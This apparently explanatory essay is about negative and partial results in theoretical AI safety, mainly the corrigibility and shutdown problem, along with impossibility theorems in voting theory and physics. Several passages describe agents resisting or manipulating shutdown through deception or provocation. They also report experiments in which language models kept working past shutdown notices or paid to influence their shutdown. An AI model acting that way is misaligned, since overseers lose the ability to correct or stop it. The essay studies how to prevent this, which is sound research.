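# Valuing partial and negative results in theoretical AI safety research

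## The ways an open problem in agent foundations can end

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what it is to be a goal-directed reasoner. Its practitioners want to make advanced AI safe and work mainly with definitions and proofs. One open problem is to describe mathematically a "corrigible" agent, one that lets people correct it or switch it off. Another is to work out how good or bad the long-run future would be if a powerful AI maximised a goal that only roughly matched human values.

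Work on open problems in agent foundations often ends without the theorem researchers wanted. Instead, someone finds a counterexample, proves that the desired properties are inconsistent, or settles an easier case. The value of these results ranges from very high to almost none, and is hard to predict.

The route from a theorem to a working AI system is indirect even when the research succeeds. *How theory can help AI safety*, an undated essay, concedes that papers on category theory will hardly change what programmers at OpenAI type. The most direct use of a theory is calculation, as when Newton computed the paths of projectiles, but the essay doesn't expect that from agent foundations. A theorem can also establish that something is possible in principle. Einstein's E = mc² did this for nuclear energy, and a mathematical description of a corrigible agent would likewise give engineers a reason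 to build to that specification. Or a theorem can establish that something is impractical, a negative result that is useful in itself. For example, chaos theory lets forecasters calculate how fast the errors in a weather forecast grow, which is a strong reason not to attempt one a month ahead.

The essay mostly predicts rougher results. Programmers don't need to count steps to avoid algorithms whose running time grows with the cube of the input size. A theorem about agents might similarly establish that the probability of some kind of outcome shrinks exponentially, or that a certain way of training produces corrigible agents with a probability above zero. Further work would then have to determine how large that probability is.

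### Counterexamples, barriers and other endings

A counterexample to a conjecture that every object of some kind has a certain property is an object of that kind that lacks it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced the first construction of a non-sofic group (roughly, an algebraic structure that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate). This settled the question of whether all groups are sofic, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers described days later as one of the most important in group theory, judging from talks he had attended (Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*).

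An impossibility theorem proves that a stated set of conditions cannot all hold together. Alan Turing's result on the halting problem, for instance, shows that no program can accept every program as input and always report correctly whether that input will eventually stop. A failed problem can be weakened by relaxing the goal, adding assumptions or narrowing the domain, and this has worked well for the halting problem. The blog post *are impossibility proofs possible* (2009) points out that most programs people actually write are easy to check. A program whose loops all have fixed bounds must halt, for example, and Byron Cook of Microsoft had good success with TERMINATOR, a system that looks for programs liable to hang.

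A partial result is a theorem that establishes part of what an open problem requires. One kind is a solution to a weakened variant of the problem. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the "nontrivial" zeros of a certain function have real part 1/2. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved a weakened variant, that none has a real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, explain that earlier work had excluded only a narrowing sliver of the strip where zeros could lie, and that many other theorems, previously proved only by assuming an unproved conjecture, now became unconditional. Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the full Riemann hypothesis.

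A barrier result proves that a class of methods cannot settle a question, but leaves the question itself open. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that a large family of standard arguments cannot decide whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Nobody has settled the question since. The term "no-go theorem" is ambiguous. The blog post *no go theorems* (2013) uses it for results about styles of argument, but notes that physicists more often use it for a state or action that is itself impossible.

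A near-miss is an attempted proof or construction that fails at an identifiable step or falls short by a measurable amount. OpenAI's October release of results on 372 problems contained several. Within four days, three proofs had been removed and fourteen others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal at the frontier of mathematics.

The last way an open problem can end is abandonment, which leaves the least trace because people who drop a line of work seldom write a paper about it. Particle physics has an unusually well-documented case.

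### What an impossibility theorem leaves open

In the 1960s physicists hoped to merge two types of symmetry: external symmetries, which act on space and time, and internal ones, which exchange kinds of particle, such as protons and neutrons. A merger might have explained why the proton and the neutron differ slightly in mass, and put particles of different spin into one family. Nearly everyone gave up after a series of theorems between 1964 and 1967. In the last and best known, Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that under five stated conditions the two types can only be combined in a way that leaves neither affecting the other.

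Between 1971 and 1974, three groups with quite different aims combined the symmetries anyway, in what physicists now call supersymmetry. The weak point in Coleman and Mandula's argument was an assumption outside their five conditions. They had taken for granted that a structure called a Lie algebra represents the symmetries, and the three groups used a more general one, the graded Lie algebra, which had been in the mathematical literature since the mid-1950s.

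In *No-Go Theorems* (2021), the philosopher of science Radin Dardashti builds a general account on this episode, describing a no-go theorem as a contradiction between two sets of elements. The first set contains physical assumptions P, the mathematical structure M that represents them, and the framework F in which the derivation takes place, which can be pure mathematics, a particular theory, or a toy model. The second contains a goal G and sometimes well-supported background assumptions B. If P, M and F contradict G or B, at least one of the five has to change, but logic alone is not enough to determine which.

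Giving up G ends the research programme. Giving up P usually means dropping the least defensible assumption, or splitting it in two and dropping only half. Changing F means posing the question in another setting, where the result may no longer hold. Giving up M is different because nobody can show that a mathematical structure is "impossible". Researchers can only try a more general structure and see whether the contradiction returns. Since they can't try every possible structure, Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems are at first best understood as "go theorems", which show where to look next but are unreliable grounds for stopping.

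The second half of that conclusion has better support than the first. The supersymmetry case shows that the theorem was a poor reason to stop. But the three groups did not use it as a map, since none of their original papers cited it. Dardashti's other examples (the most famous is John von Neumann's 1932 argument against hidden variables in quantum mechanics) are also mostly theorems that somebody later found a way around. Without a count of the theorems that held, researchers cannot use these examples to estimate how likely they are to find a way around one.

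The goal also needs exact wording, because a theorem that rules out one version may not rule out a more modest one. Cuffaro (2016), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, argues that some theorems that are striking as claims about the foundations of quantum mechanics lose all force when the question is which classical devices people could build to reproduce quantum statistics. Similarly, the undecidability of the halting problem rules out a checker that works for every program, but it is little obstacle to building a useful one.

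This carries over to agent foundations with one important change. In physics, most of the elements other than the goal are, or at least seem, part of well-confirmed theory, so physicists tend to blame the goal. Agent foundations has much less well-confirmed theory. When a theorem there counts against the possibility of an agent that is both useful and willing to be shut down, or of one that can trust its successors by proof, the problem may well be how the theorem represents an agent.

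### Whether the field is mathematics or science

Alex Altair, who works in agent foundations, thinks the field is not properly science or mathematics. Scientists look for theories that predict observed phenomena, whereas mathematicians derive theorems from axioms that need not match anything real. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes researchers in the field as wanting to understand a real phenomenon by almost purely mathematical means, while still being unsure which mathematical objects are the right ones.

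Altair finds it hard even to think of a relevant experiment. Powerful agents do not exist yet, building one to study would be far too dangerous, and current AI models do not display the phenomenon. On this view, researchers already have the information they need but do not understand it. The theory of computation is the precedent. Once people had a good definition of computation, they could prove important things about computers without examining the machines again.

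The longest reply came from an anonymous commenter, a self-described outsider to AI safety. The commenter argued that for every simplified model that predicts well, a million similar-looking ones fail, and only testing them against data separates them. The elegant theories that people remember are the ones that survived. Data on agency is available, because humans and present-day AI models are both agents to some degree, and experiments on the models are cheap. The commenter therefore saw no reason to trust the partial results of a theory of agency that yields nothing about either. They added that computation may be almost unique in how neatly it formalises.

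Another commenter, aysja, answered by listing concepts that came more from thought than from measurement, including Einstein's relativity of simultaneity, information theory and Turing machines. Aysja added that most experiments fail too, and that a failure rate doesn't measure how much the successes were worth. The anonymous commenter replied that scientists had then tested those ideas hard and discarded some of them.

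Altair's reply narrowed the gap by explaining that the remark about experiments had meant things like running code on neural networks, and that whether an assumption matches reality is a constant worry. After more than three years, Altair had no theory that made claims strong enough to test, and would not be surprised to need a few more years. In the same thread under *Agent foundations*, Cole Wyeth offered one apparently correct prediction, though Wyeth called the connection very loose. The prediction was that language models would, without extra training, approximate a theoretically ideal method of prediction fairly well.

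So the two sides disagree less about whether theory must eventually be tested against evidence than about how long the test can safely wait. The objection still has considerable force, because until the test comes, a proof can be flawless and still concern a formal object that shares only a name with the thing people care about. This makes negative results especially hard to interpret. A counterexample to a formal definition of corrigibility might mean that corrigible agents are impossible or just that the definition was bad, and the proof will look the same either way.

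The definition of computation that Altair holds up as a model came out of a negative result. Altair had written that Turing worked out computability in order to build better computers. In the thread, the commenter dsj, recalling Andrew Hodges's biography, replied that Turing was working on a problem in pure mathematics, David Hilbert's *Entscheidungsproblem*, which asked for a mechanical procedure to decide whether any given logical statement is provable. Turing proved that no such procedure exists, and to do that he first had to define precisely what a procedure is.

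### How often prominent problems end in counterexamples

Recent AI results allow a rough count of how often open problems in mathematics at large end in counterexamples. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) wrote in December that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. Gowers had observed in August that almost all of the most famous problems AI had solved had fallen to counterexamples. Across OpenAI's October release as a whole, however, Leech and colleagues put the share of counterexamples at 78 of 372, or 21%. That count covers one company's model, so it doesn't show how often the problems that people solve end in counterexamples.

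The other 79% includes some disproofs, because Leech and colleagues count a result as general whether it proves or disproves a universal statement. The category is also ambiguous. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every odd number beyond some point N is a sum of three primes. Gowers notes that one could formally describe this as exhibiting an N that refutes a claim about all N, yet everybody calls it a theorem. He suggests asking which variable the mathematician was really struggling with, but two people sorting the same problems could easily disagree about that.

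Shares of solved problems also don't show how many attempts produced no result. OpenAI's 372 problems came from about 4,000 posed to the model. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%, so partial results were a substantial part even of the successes. Partial results are even more common among problems that remain open. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a list that AI models ranked by importance, marks 243 entries as open with subcases solved and 238 simply as open, though only 148 of the 500 have a dated status note.

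It is doubtful how much of this applies to agent foundations. A famous conjecture has a fixed statement, and usually many people have tested it before anyone resolves it. The problem of corrigibility is partly to find a definition, so there may be no statement to refute until somebody proposes one, and a counterexample then refutes the proposal but leaves the problem open. One batch of results in mathematics is no evidence that the field's younger and less tested conjectures fall to counterexamples more often than 21% of the time, though one might guess that they do. The share of conjectures that fall to counterexamples also doesn't show what mathematicians were able to do with those counterexamples afterwards.

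## Impossibility theorems as lists of conflicting conditions: voting and AI shutdown

Kenneth Arrow published his impossibility theorem in 1951, so economists and philosophers have had seventy-five years to work out what to do about it. Arrow wanted a way to turn individual rankings of some options, such as candidates or distributions of income, into one collective ranking. The obvious method is to put each pair of options to a majority vote, but it can fail with only three voters:

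- Voter 1 ranks A over B over C.
- Voter 2 ranks B over C over A.
- Voter 3 ranks C over A over B.

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B. Voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C. But voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A and the collective preference is circular. Whichever option the group picks, two of the three voters prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, and for a long time people responded by studying other voting methods one at a time.

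Arrow started from the other end. He listed properties that a method ought to have and asked which methods have all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets them out as five conditions:

- Unrestricted Domain: the method works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social Ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
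- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- Non-Dictatorship: there is nobody whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.
- Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives: the collective comparison of two options depends only on how individuals compare those two.

Arrow proved that with at least three options and at least two voters, no method meets all five.

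Pairwise majority voting fails Social Ordering. The Borda count, which gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second, always produces a ranking but fails Independence. With the three voters above, every option scores 3. If voter 1 moves C from third place to second, the scores become 3 for A, 2 for B and 4 for C. A now ranks above B, although no voter has changed how they rank A against B.

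Some writers, following William Riker, concluded that the idea of government by the will of the people is incoherent. Others kept the idea and gave up one of the conflicting conditions.

One way to give up Unrestricted Domain comes from Duncan Black, who was already studying voting methods in 1948. Suppose the options lie on a line, like low, medium and high tax rates, and each voter has a favourite and likes the other options less and less in either direction from it. These preferences are called single-peaked. With an odd number of voters, majority voting then always yields a ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top.

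Morreau (2014) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that Condorcet's three voters do not fit this pattern on any ordering of the options. A voter with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle of three options last, but each of A, B and C is last on somebody's list. If voter 3 switches to C over B over A, B can go in the middle. The cycle disappears, because B now beats both A and C, and C beats A.

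This escape works only for groups that disagree along a single line, as a committee setting a tax rate may well do. It probably won't work for a country choosing its taxes, schools and foreign policy together.

Amartya Sen changed the information that goes into the method. Arrow allowed only rankings, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Sen extended the framework to include how much utility each person gets from each option. Suppose voter 1 gets 10 from A, 6 from B and 0 from C; voter 2 gets 10 from B, 1 from C and 0 from A; and voter 3 gets 10 from C, 2 from A and 0 from B. The totals are 12 for A, 16 for B and 11 for C, so there is no cycle. But if voter 3 feels everything twice as strongly as these numbers show, C's total rises to 21 and C wins. Anyone who adds utilities this way has to defend a common unit for different people's welfare, which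 can't be found from the rankings.

### Why an AI may have a stake in its off switch

The shutdown problem also starts from a list of modest requirements that conflict. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the action with the highest average payoff, weighting each outcome by its probability. If such an agent would achieve more by running than by stopping, anything that makes it less likely to be stopped raises its average payoff. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if ...", so the agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown without having a survival instinct.

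Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, looked for a utility function that would remove this incentive. They wanted the agent to shut down when someone presses a button and to have no reason to prevent or cause the press. The agent should also build only successors and helpers that obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

In their model, the agent acts once, the programmers press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. It gets its normal utility if nobody presses the button and a fixed utility if somebody does. The difficulty is choosing the fixed utility. Suppose, using invented numbers, that honest work yields 10 if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is 50%. The agent can cut that chance to 10% by deceiving the programmers, which lowers its normal utility by 1. If the fixed utility is 0, honesty yields 5 on average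 and deception yields 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the agent deceives. If the fixed utility is 100, honesty yields 55 on average. But if the agent can raise the chance of a press to 90% by provoking the programmers, again lowering its normal utility by 1, provocation yields 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.9, so the agent might do harm on purpose to get itself switched off.

Soares and colleagues proved in general that a payoff below one threshold gives the agent an incentive to prevent the button press, and a payoff above another gives it an incentive to cause the press. With the numbers here, the payoff is safe between 7.75 and 10.25. This range narrows as the agent loses less by manipulation, and if it loses nothing, only a payoff of exactly 10 is safe.

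That suggests giving the agent exactly the utility it would otherwise have expected, so that it doesn't care whether the button is pressed. This approach is called utility indifference. Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) motivates it with the example of a guard who keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that defects. Indifference removes the reason an ordinary AI would have to take control of the explosives or the guard.

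An agent that is indifferent to its shutdown button has nothing to gain from keeping it in working order. If repairing the button would lower the agent's utility by 1 unit, it won't make the repair, and if a successor is slightly easier to build without a button, it will leave the button out. Arbital's explanatory article *Utility indifference* lists among the aims of this research that the AI should want to preserve the switch, not merely tolerate it. *Human Control* (2023) makes a similar criticism and adds that the indifferent agent has no incentive to make sure its instructions are correct. Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet demonstrated a proposal that satisfied all five requirements, and called the problem "wide-open".

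### Thornley's three theorems

The 2015 theorems cover only agents that maximise expected utility, so a different sort of agent might do better. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems from weaker conditions. They concern trajectories, which are roughly an agent's possible lives, and lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories based on the agent's own beliefs. An agent weakly prefers one lottery to another if it prefers the first or is indifferent between them.

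| Condition | What it requires of the agent | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available | First, Second, Third |
| Transitivity | If it weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z | First, Second, Third |
| Backward Induction | It predicts what it would do at the next step and evaluates its present actions accordingly | First |
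| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It does not care whether it tampered with the button, only about everything else in the trajectory | First |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between prospects it is indifferent between leaves it indifferent | First |
| Better Chances | It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one | First |
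| Completeness | Given any two lotteries, it weakly prefers at least one of them to the other | Second, Third |
| Pareto Indifference | It is indifferent between trajectories with the same achievement at every step and the same time of shutdown | Third |
| Patience | In some cases it accepts less now for more later, and refuses more now for less later | Third |

The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. If the agent prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent a press. If it prefers the other outcome, it will reliably try to cause one. The agent doesn't care about tampering in itself, so it compares its actions only by how likely they make a press. Better Chances then implies that it will choose the action that makes its preferred outcome most likely.

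This would be harmless if the agent rarely had a preference about the button. But by the Second Theorem, an agent with no preference between X and Y prefers any improvement on X to Y, and any improvement on Y to X. This limits how often it can lack a preference. Thornley imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts. It can have a short or a long life and discover between zero and five facts in either, and among lives of the same length it prefers more facts. That makes 36 pairs of one short and one long life. The agent can lack a preference in at most six of them, so in at least thirty it has a preference about whether it is shut down early.

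The Third Theorem shows that an agent with any patience will sometimes sacrifice achievement now to affect shutdown later, so we can't rely on manipulating the button being too much trouble. For example, suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and places no value on an extra step in which it discovers nothing. Then it will give up the 50 facts if that prevents a shutdown and lets it discover the 101. A more patient agent will give up more, and patience is a large part of what makes an agent useful.

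For each condition, Thornley then asks whether engineers could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether the violation would keep the agent safe to shut down. An agent that violated Backward Induction could not think even one step ahead. Armstrong's indifference method violates Option Set Independence, but has the faults already described. Engineers could also train an agent to dislike tampering with the button, but tampering has no simple definition, and an agent that has learned not to block the button might still build a decoy or talk people out of pressing it. Its dislike might also be too weak to stop it from taking an unusually good opportunity to tamper. In 2024 Thornley found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes.

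Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. An agent that hears people urgently asking it to shut down should treat the request as evidence that carrying on will be disastrous, and may then prefer to stop. An agent that cares about human wishes also won't be indifferent between obeying the request and defying it, so the condition about button manipulation fails. Thorstad cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 kept solving maths problems past a shutdown notice between 88% and 95% of the time. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models how to comply with the shutdown instruction, they stopped resisting.

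Whether this rescues the agent depends on what it has learned to care about. Soares and colleagues had already described an AI that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction and is uncertain how to do it. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist people who wanted to switch it off to stop it drugging them. It would treat their complaints only as evidence about how to achieve a goal they had never meant to give it. Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show such agents to be likely. Thornley's proposals are for cases where training has gone wrong, so the disagreement is mostly about how badly training could go wrong.

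### Giving up complete preferences

Thornley eventually chose to give up the Completeness condition. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). An agent counts as preferring one option to another if it always chooses the first, and as lacking a preference between them if it chooses at random.

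If the fact-finder is a POST agent, it always chooses a long life with four facts over a long life with three. It picks at random between a short life with three facts and a long one with three. It also picks at random between the short life with three and the long one with four, and would do so even if the long life held a million facts. Completeness and Transitivity together rule out this pattern, because an agent that is indifferent between the two lives with three facts must prefer the long life with four to the short one. Thornley notes that people have similar gaps in their preferences. Someone with no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream may still have none after chocolate chips are added to the mint. A bad enough ingredient would give that person a preference, but no change of any size gives a POST agent a preference between lives of different lengths.

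An agent that chooses at random between lengths might also resist shutdown at random. Thornley replies that a competent agent in the real world never chooses between guaranteed lengths, because every action leaves some chance of each length. One action might give a 99% chance of stopping after one step and another a 1% chance. Thornley counts both as lotteries of the same length because the possible lengths are the same, so the agent can have a definite preference between them.

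Thornley adds a condition called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts to determine which option the agent will prefer. For example, someone who doesn't mind which ice cream they get won't bribe the seller to make one flavour more likely. From this condition and an extension of POST to lotteries, Thornley derives Neutrality, which means that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between different lengths of life.

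An example with an AI that cares only about paperclips shows how this works:

| | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Average number of paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip, probability 0.9 | 3 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 2 paperclips, probability 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its average number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options one length at a time. Resisting is worse in both columns, so the neutral agent allows the shutdown. The main attraction of the proposal is that the agent does this even though its goal is thoroughly misaligned.

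One objection is that agents with incomplete preferences are open to money pumps, sequences of trades that leave them paying for something they could have had for free. An agent that noticed this might fill in the gaps in its preferences and lose the protection those gaps provide. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid money pumps by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but for engineering purposes it only has to be possible.

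The guarantee is also limited to cases in which the agent would have to give something up to resist. If resisting requires no sacrifice, Neutrality doesn't prescribe a choice. A reply in the online discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a later paper on the proposal, concedes that POST by itself doesn't prevent an agent from creating other agents that lack it. The reply adds that exact copies would inherit the neutrality, and that a POST agent would not give anything up to hide what it was doing. Even so, the creation of successors was one of the cases in which utility indifference failed.

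A less obvious difficulty is extending POST from choices where the length is certain to lotteries. If a competent agent always faces lotteries of the same length, then POST directly governs only choices that the agent will never face outside training. The approach therefore depends on an agent that learns to choose at random in training later refusing to make sacrifices for a longer life. The proof derives this refusal from the random choice, but only for agents that meet the condition about costly shifts, and experiments are needed to determine whether trained systems meet it.

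### Experiments on incomplete preferences

The training method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length of life. Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, first tried it on simple agents that collect coins on a grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, moved to neural networks. In their grids the agent stops after a set number of moves unless it steps on a square that delays shutdown. It plays each grid 32 times without remembering the earlier rounds. In round i, a coin of value c earns

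λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is 0.9, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of available lengths and m is the most it could collect in a life of that length. For example, in round three, with two lengths available and two long lives behind it, the agent gets 0.9 times the normal reward for another long life and about 1.11 times for a short one. It would do best to alternate, but it can't remember its last choice, so it has to randomise.

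Cullen and colleagues trained agents on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. They measured randomness from 0 to 1, where 1 means a fifty-fifty split between two lengths of life, and "usefulness" as the share of available coins the agent collected given its length of life. Ordinary agents scored 0 on randomness, and the specially trained ones scored 0.75 and 0.77, depending on the learning algorithm. The specially trained agents were also more useful, scoring 0.74 with both algorithms, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for ordinary agents. The researchers suspect that randomising reduced overfitting.

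The published results for language models have changed. In the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, Cullen and colleagues reported that the training roughly halved the average probability of influencing shutdown, from 0.62 to 0.30 in a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in a Llama model. In October 2026 they announced that some of their language-model results partly reflected the order in which the prompts listed the options. They reran the experiments with larger models and randomised the order.

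The new training set has 2,048 prompts that describe a task and let the model choose its shutdown time and the quality of its work. The most important test instead lets the model spend effort on changing the odds of an early shutdown. In one prompt, the model faces a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with work scoring 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, with work scoring 9. It can change the odds to 25% and 75%, but its work will then score only 1 or 7. That raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5 but lowers the score at each shutdown time, so a neutral agent declines. In a follow-up test, the expected gains are smaller, with a median of 0.4 points.

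| Model | Randomness after special training | Paid to influence shutdown: ordinary → special training | Same, when the gain is small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 87% → 68% | 71% → 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.76 | 98% → 93% | 91% → 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.65 | 86% → 66% | 76% → 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.88 | 94% → 75% | 93% → 71% |

The effect is real. Training that merely made the models more erratic would push their answers towards 50%, but Qwen and Granite fall below 50% when the gain is small. The models still influence shutdown at least 95% of the time when this improves their work at a given shutdown time.

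These results suggest that a model can come close to POST where engineers trained it and still be far from Neutrality. The clearest example is gpt-oss, which scored 0.88 on randomness, close to the 0.90 or so that a model choosing perfectly at random would score with eight answers per prompt. The model still pays to influence its shutdown in three quarters of its answers. Either the randomness doesn't carry over to uncertain choices or the model violates another of the conditions in the proof. These are small models answering written questions, and more capable agents may behave differently.

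Thorstad's other main objection is that the method imposes a "safety tax". In one of his grids, the agent has two moves and can press a button to get three more, enough to collect an extra coin. A standard agent learns to press the button, while a perfectly random one presses it half the time and still gets the top score for usefulness, because the measure takes the length of the agent's life as given. Adding more coins that the agent can reach only by pressing the button can make the loss as large as one likes. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley replies that the agent randomises only when its actions determine the length of its life with certainty, which doesn't happen in the real world. But even a neutral agent would refuse to give up anything to avoid a pointless interruption, and nobody has yet measured how much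 less useful, in the ordinary sense, this makes it.

### Putting deference above the task

In 2025, Aran Nayebi took a different approach that kept preferences complete. Nayebi first proved that no single unrestricted reward function can guarantee everything that corrigibility requires, because an agent may trade safety for enough reward. Nayebi then replaced the single reward with five goals in strict order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and doing the task. Because the task comes last, no amount of success at it can make up for a loss on any of the other four.

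In the off-switch game, an AI can act at once or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off, and each may know things the other doesn't. In earlier work, the AI waited because it was uncertain about what the human wanted. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) showed that such uncertainty doesn't reliably make the AI wait, since giving either side more information can make it wait more often or less often. In Nayebi's version, waiting is the AI's highest goal, so it waits regardless of how much the human knows or how rationally the human behaves.

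Nayebi proves that the best policy for such an agent is corrigible over many steps, and that this extends to the agents it creates. If the agent learns its goals imperfectly or plans badly, the bound on the probability of failure grows only in proportion to the errors. The proof assumes that engineers can give an agent these five goals, correctly defined and in the right order.

Nayebi gives up Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, one of the conditions on Thornley's list. Thornley had thought it risky to rely on an agent violating this condition. The strict ordering addresses the worry that the agent's dislike of tampering might be too weak, but not the worry that it might learn too narrow an idea of tampering. Under this ordering, the slightest gain in deference or safety also outweighs any amount of useful work, so the agent is useful only if it often has several actions that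 are equally good on all the higher goals. Nayebi leaves open how well the method would work in present-day language models.

Nayebi shows, by a reduction from the halting problem, that no procedure can determine for every possible agent, including one an attacker has modified, whether it will stay safe forever. But an efficient randomised procedure can certify that an agent is safe over a limited period, so engineers could repeat short checks.

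A companion result concerns how hard it is to give AI systems human values. If N agents must reach approximate agreement about M objectives, then in the worst case they must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to M × N² × log(1/ε), where ε is the disagreement they will tolerate. This holds even if they are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, while doubling the number of agents quadruples it. For agents with limited computing power, the resources required can also grow exponentially with the number of situations the objectives depend on. Nayebi argues for corrigibility partly on the grounds that it involves only five goals, far fewer than all human values, though an agent would still have to learn those five well in the situations that matter most.

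Researchers can also combine the routes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a human, and argues for all three features in its title. With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of one good can match the value of even a small amount of another, much as in Nayebi's ordering.

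### Uncertainty in place of a single ranking

Peter Eckersley had earlier used population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people, to reach an idea close to incomplete preferences. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a well-known conflict in this field that begins with a small, very happy population. Adding people whose lives are barely worth living, without affecting anyone else, does not seem to make things worse. Then equalising everyone's welfare while slightly raising the average seems an improvement. But many people think the resulting large population with mediocre welfare is worse than the original one. These judgements form a cycle like Condorcet's, and several impossibility theorems show that such conflicts are hard to avoid.

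Eckersley concluded that machines making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a strict objective function, one that ranks all outcomes. They could instead have a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, or spread probability over several complete rankings. He showed that the impossibility theorems then become uncertainty theorems, which set lower bounds on how uncertain the machine must be. In Parfit's case, every complete ranking violates at least one of the three judgements, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1. The machine must therefore assign at least one judgement a probability of a third or more of being wrong.

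Eckersley and Thornley both give up Completeness, but for different reasons. Thornley deliberately creates gaps in the agent's preferences where people want it not to care. Eckersley's gaps exist because people care a great deal and can't make their judgements consistent, so the machine gets no guidance in the hardest cases. A machine with several possible rankings also needs a rule for acting on them. A rule that always combines them into one ranking brings back the original impossibility. Combining them also resembles Arrow's problem, with moral theories in place of voters.

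### Which conditions researchers can afford to lose

An impossibility theorem may be most useful when researchers can drop one of its conditions without losing what they wanted. Completeness is a fairly good example of such a condition. It was an assumption about how agents work, and nobody wants a machine to have complete preferences for their own sake, so researchers might lose little by giving it up.

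Arrow's theorem is a problem for the claim. Arrow regarded his conditions as value judgements, and giving up any of them means losing something that at least some people want. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the theorem with setting the agenda for modern social choice theory. It was useful because economists could see what each voting method gave up and choose the one whose loss mattered least for the decision at hand.

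Thornley's theorems can do something similar even if POST fails. As Thornley notes, nobody should be more confident that an agent will leave the button alone than that it violates at least one of the conditions. Reviewers can therefore quickly test a new proposal for a safe off switch by asking which condition fails. The exception is a designer who accepts the theorems' conclusion and uses it. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down, and which does useful work as a means to that end. Soares and colleagues worried that such an agent would manipulate people into pressing the button, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that it need not.

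The claim is also hard to apply in advance. In theory, Completeness looks like the least harmful condition to drop, but training language models to do without it has so far produced only a 5 to 20 percentage point drop, on the main test, in how often they give something up to try to influence shutdown. Researchers can ask at the outset whether anyone wants a condition for its own sake. If nobody does, it is a sensible one to try dropping first.

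## What logicians kept of Hilbert's programme after Gödel

David Hilbert's programme is a harder case than the shutdown problem, because Hilbert wanted every part of what proved impossible. He hoped to express all of mathematics in formal axioms and rules, and then to prove, by methods nobody could reasonably doubt, that these never lead to a contradiction. Kurt Gödel announced the first of two theorems against this plan in September 1930. Logicians who wanted to continue had to either rely on less certain methods or cover only part of mathematics.

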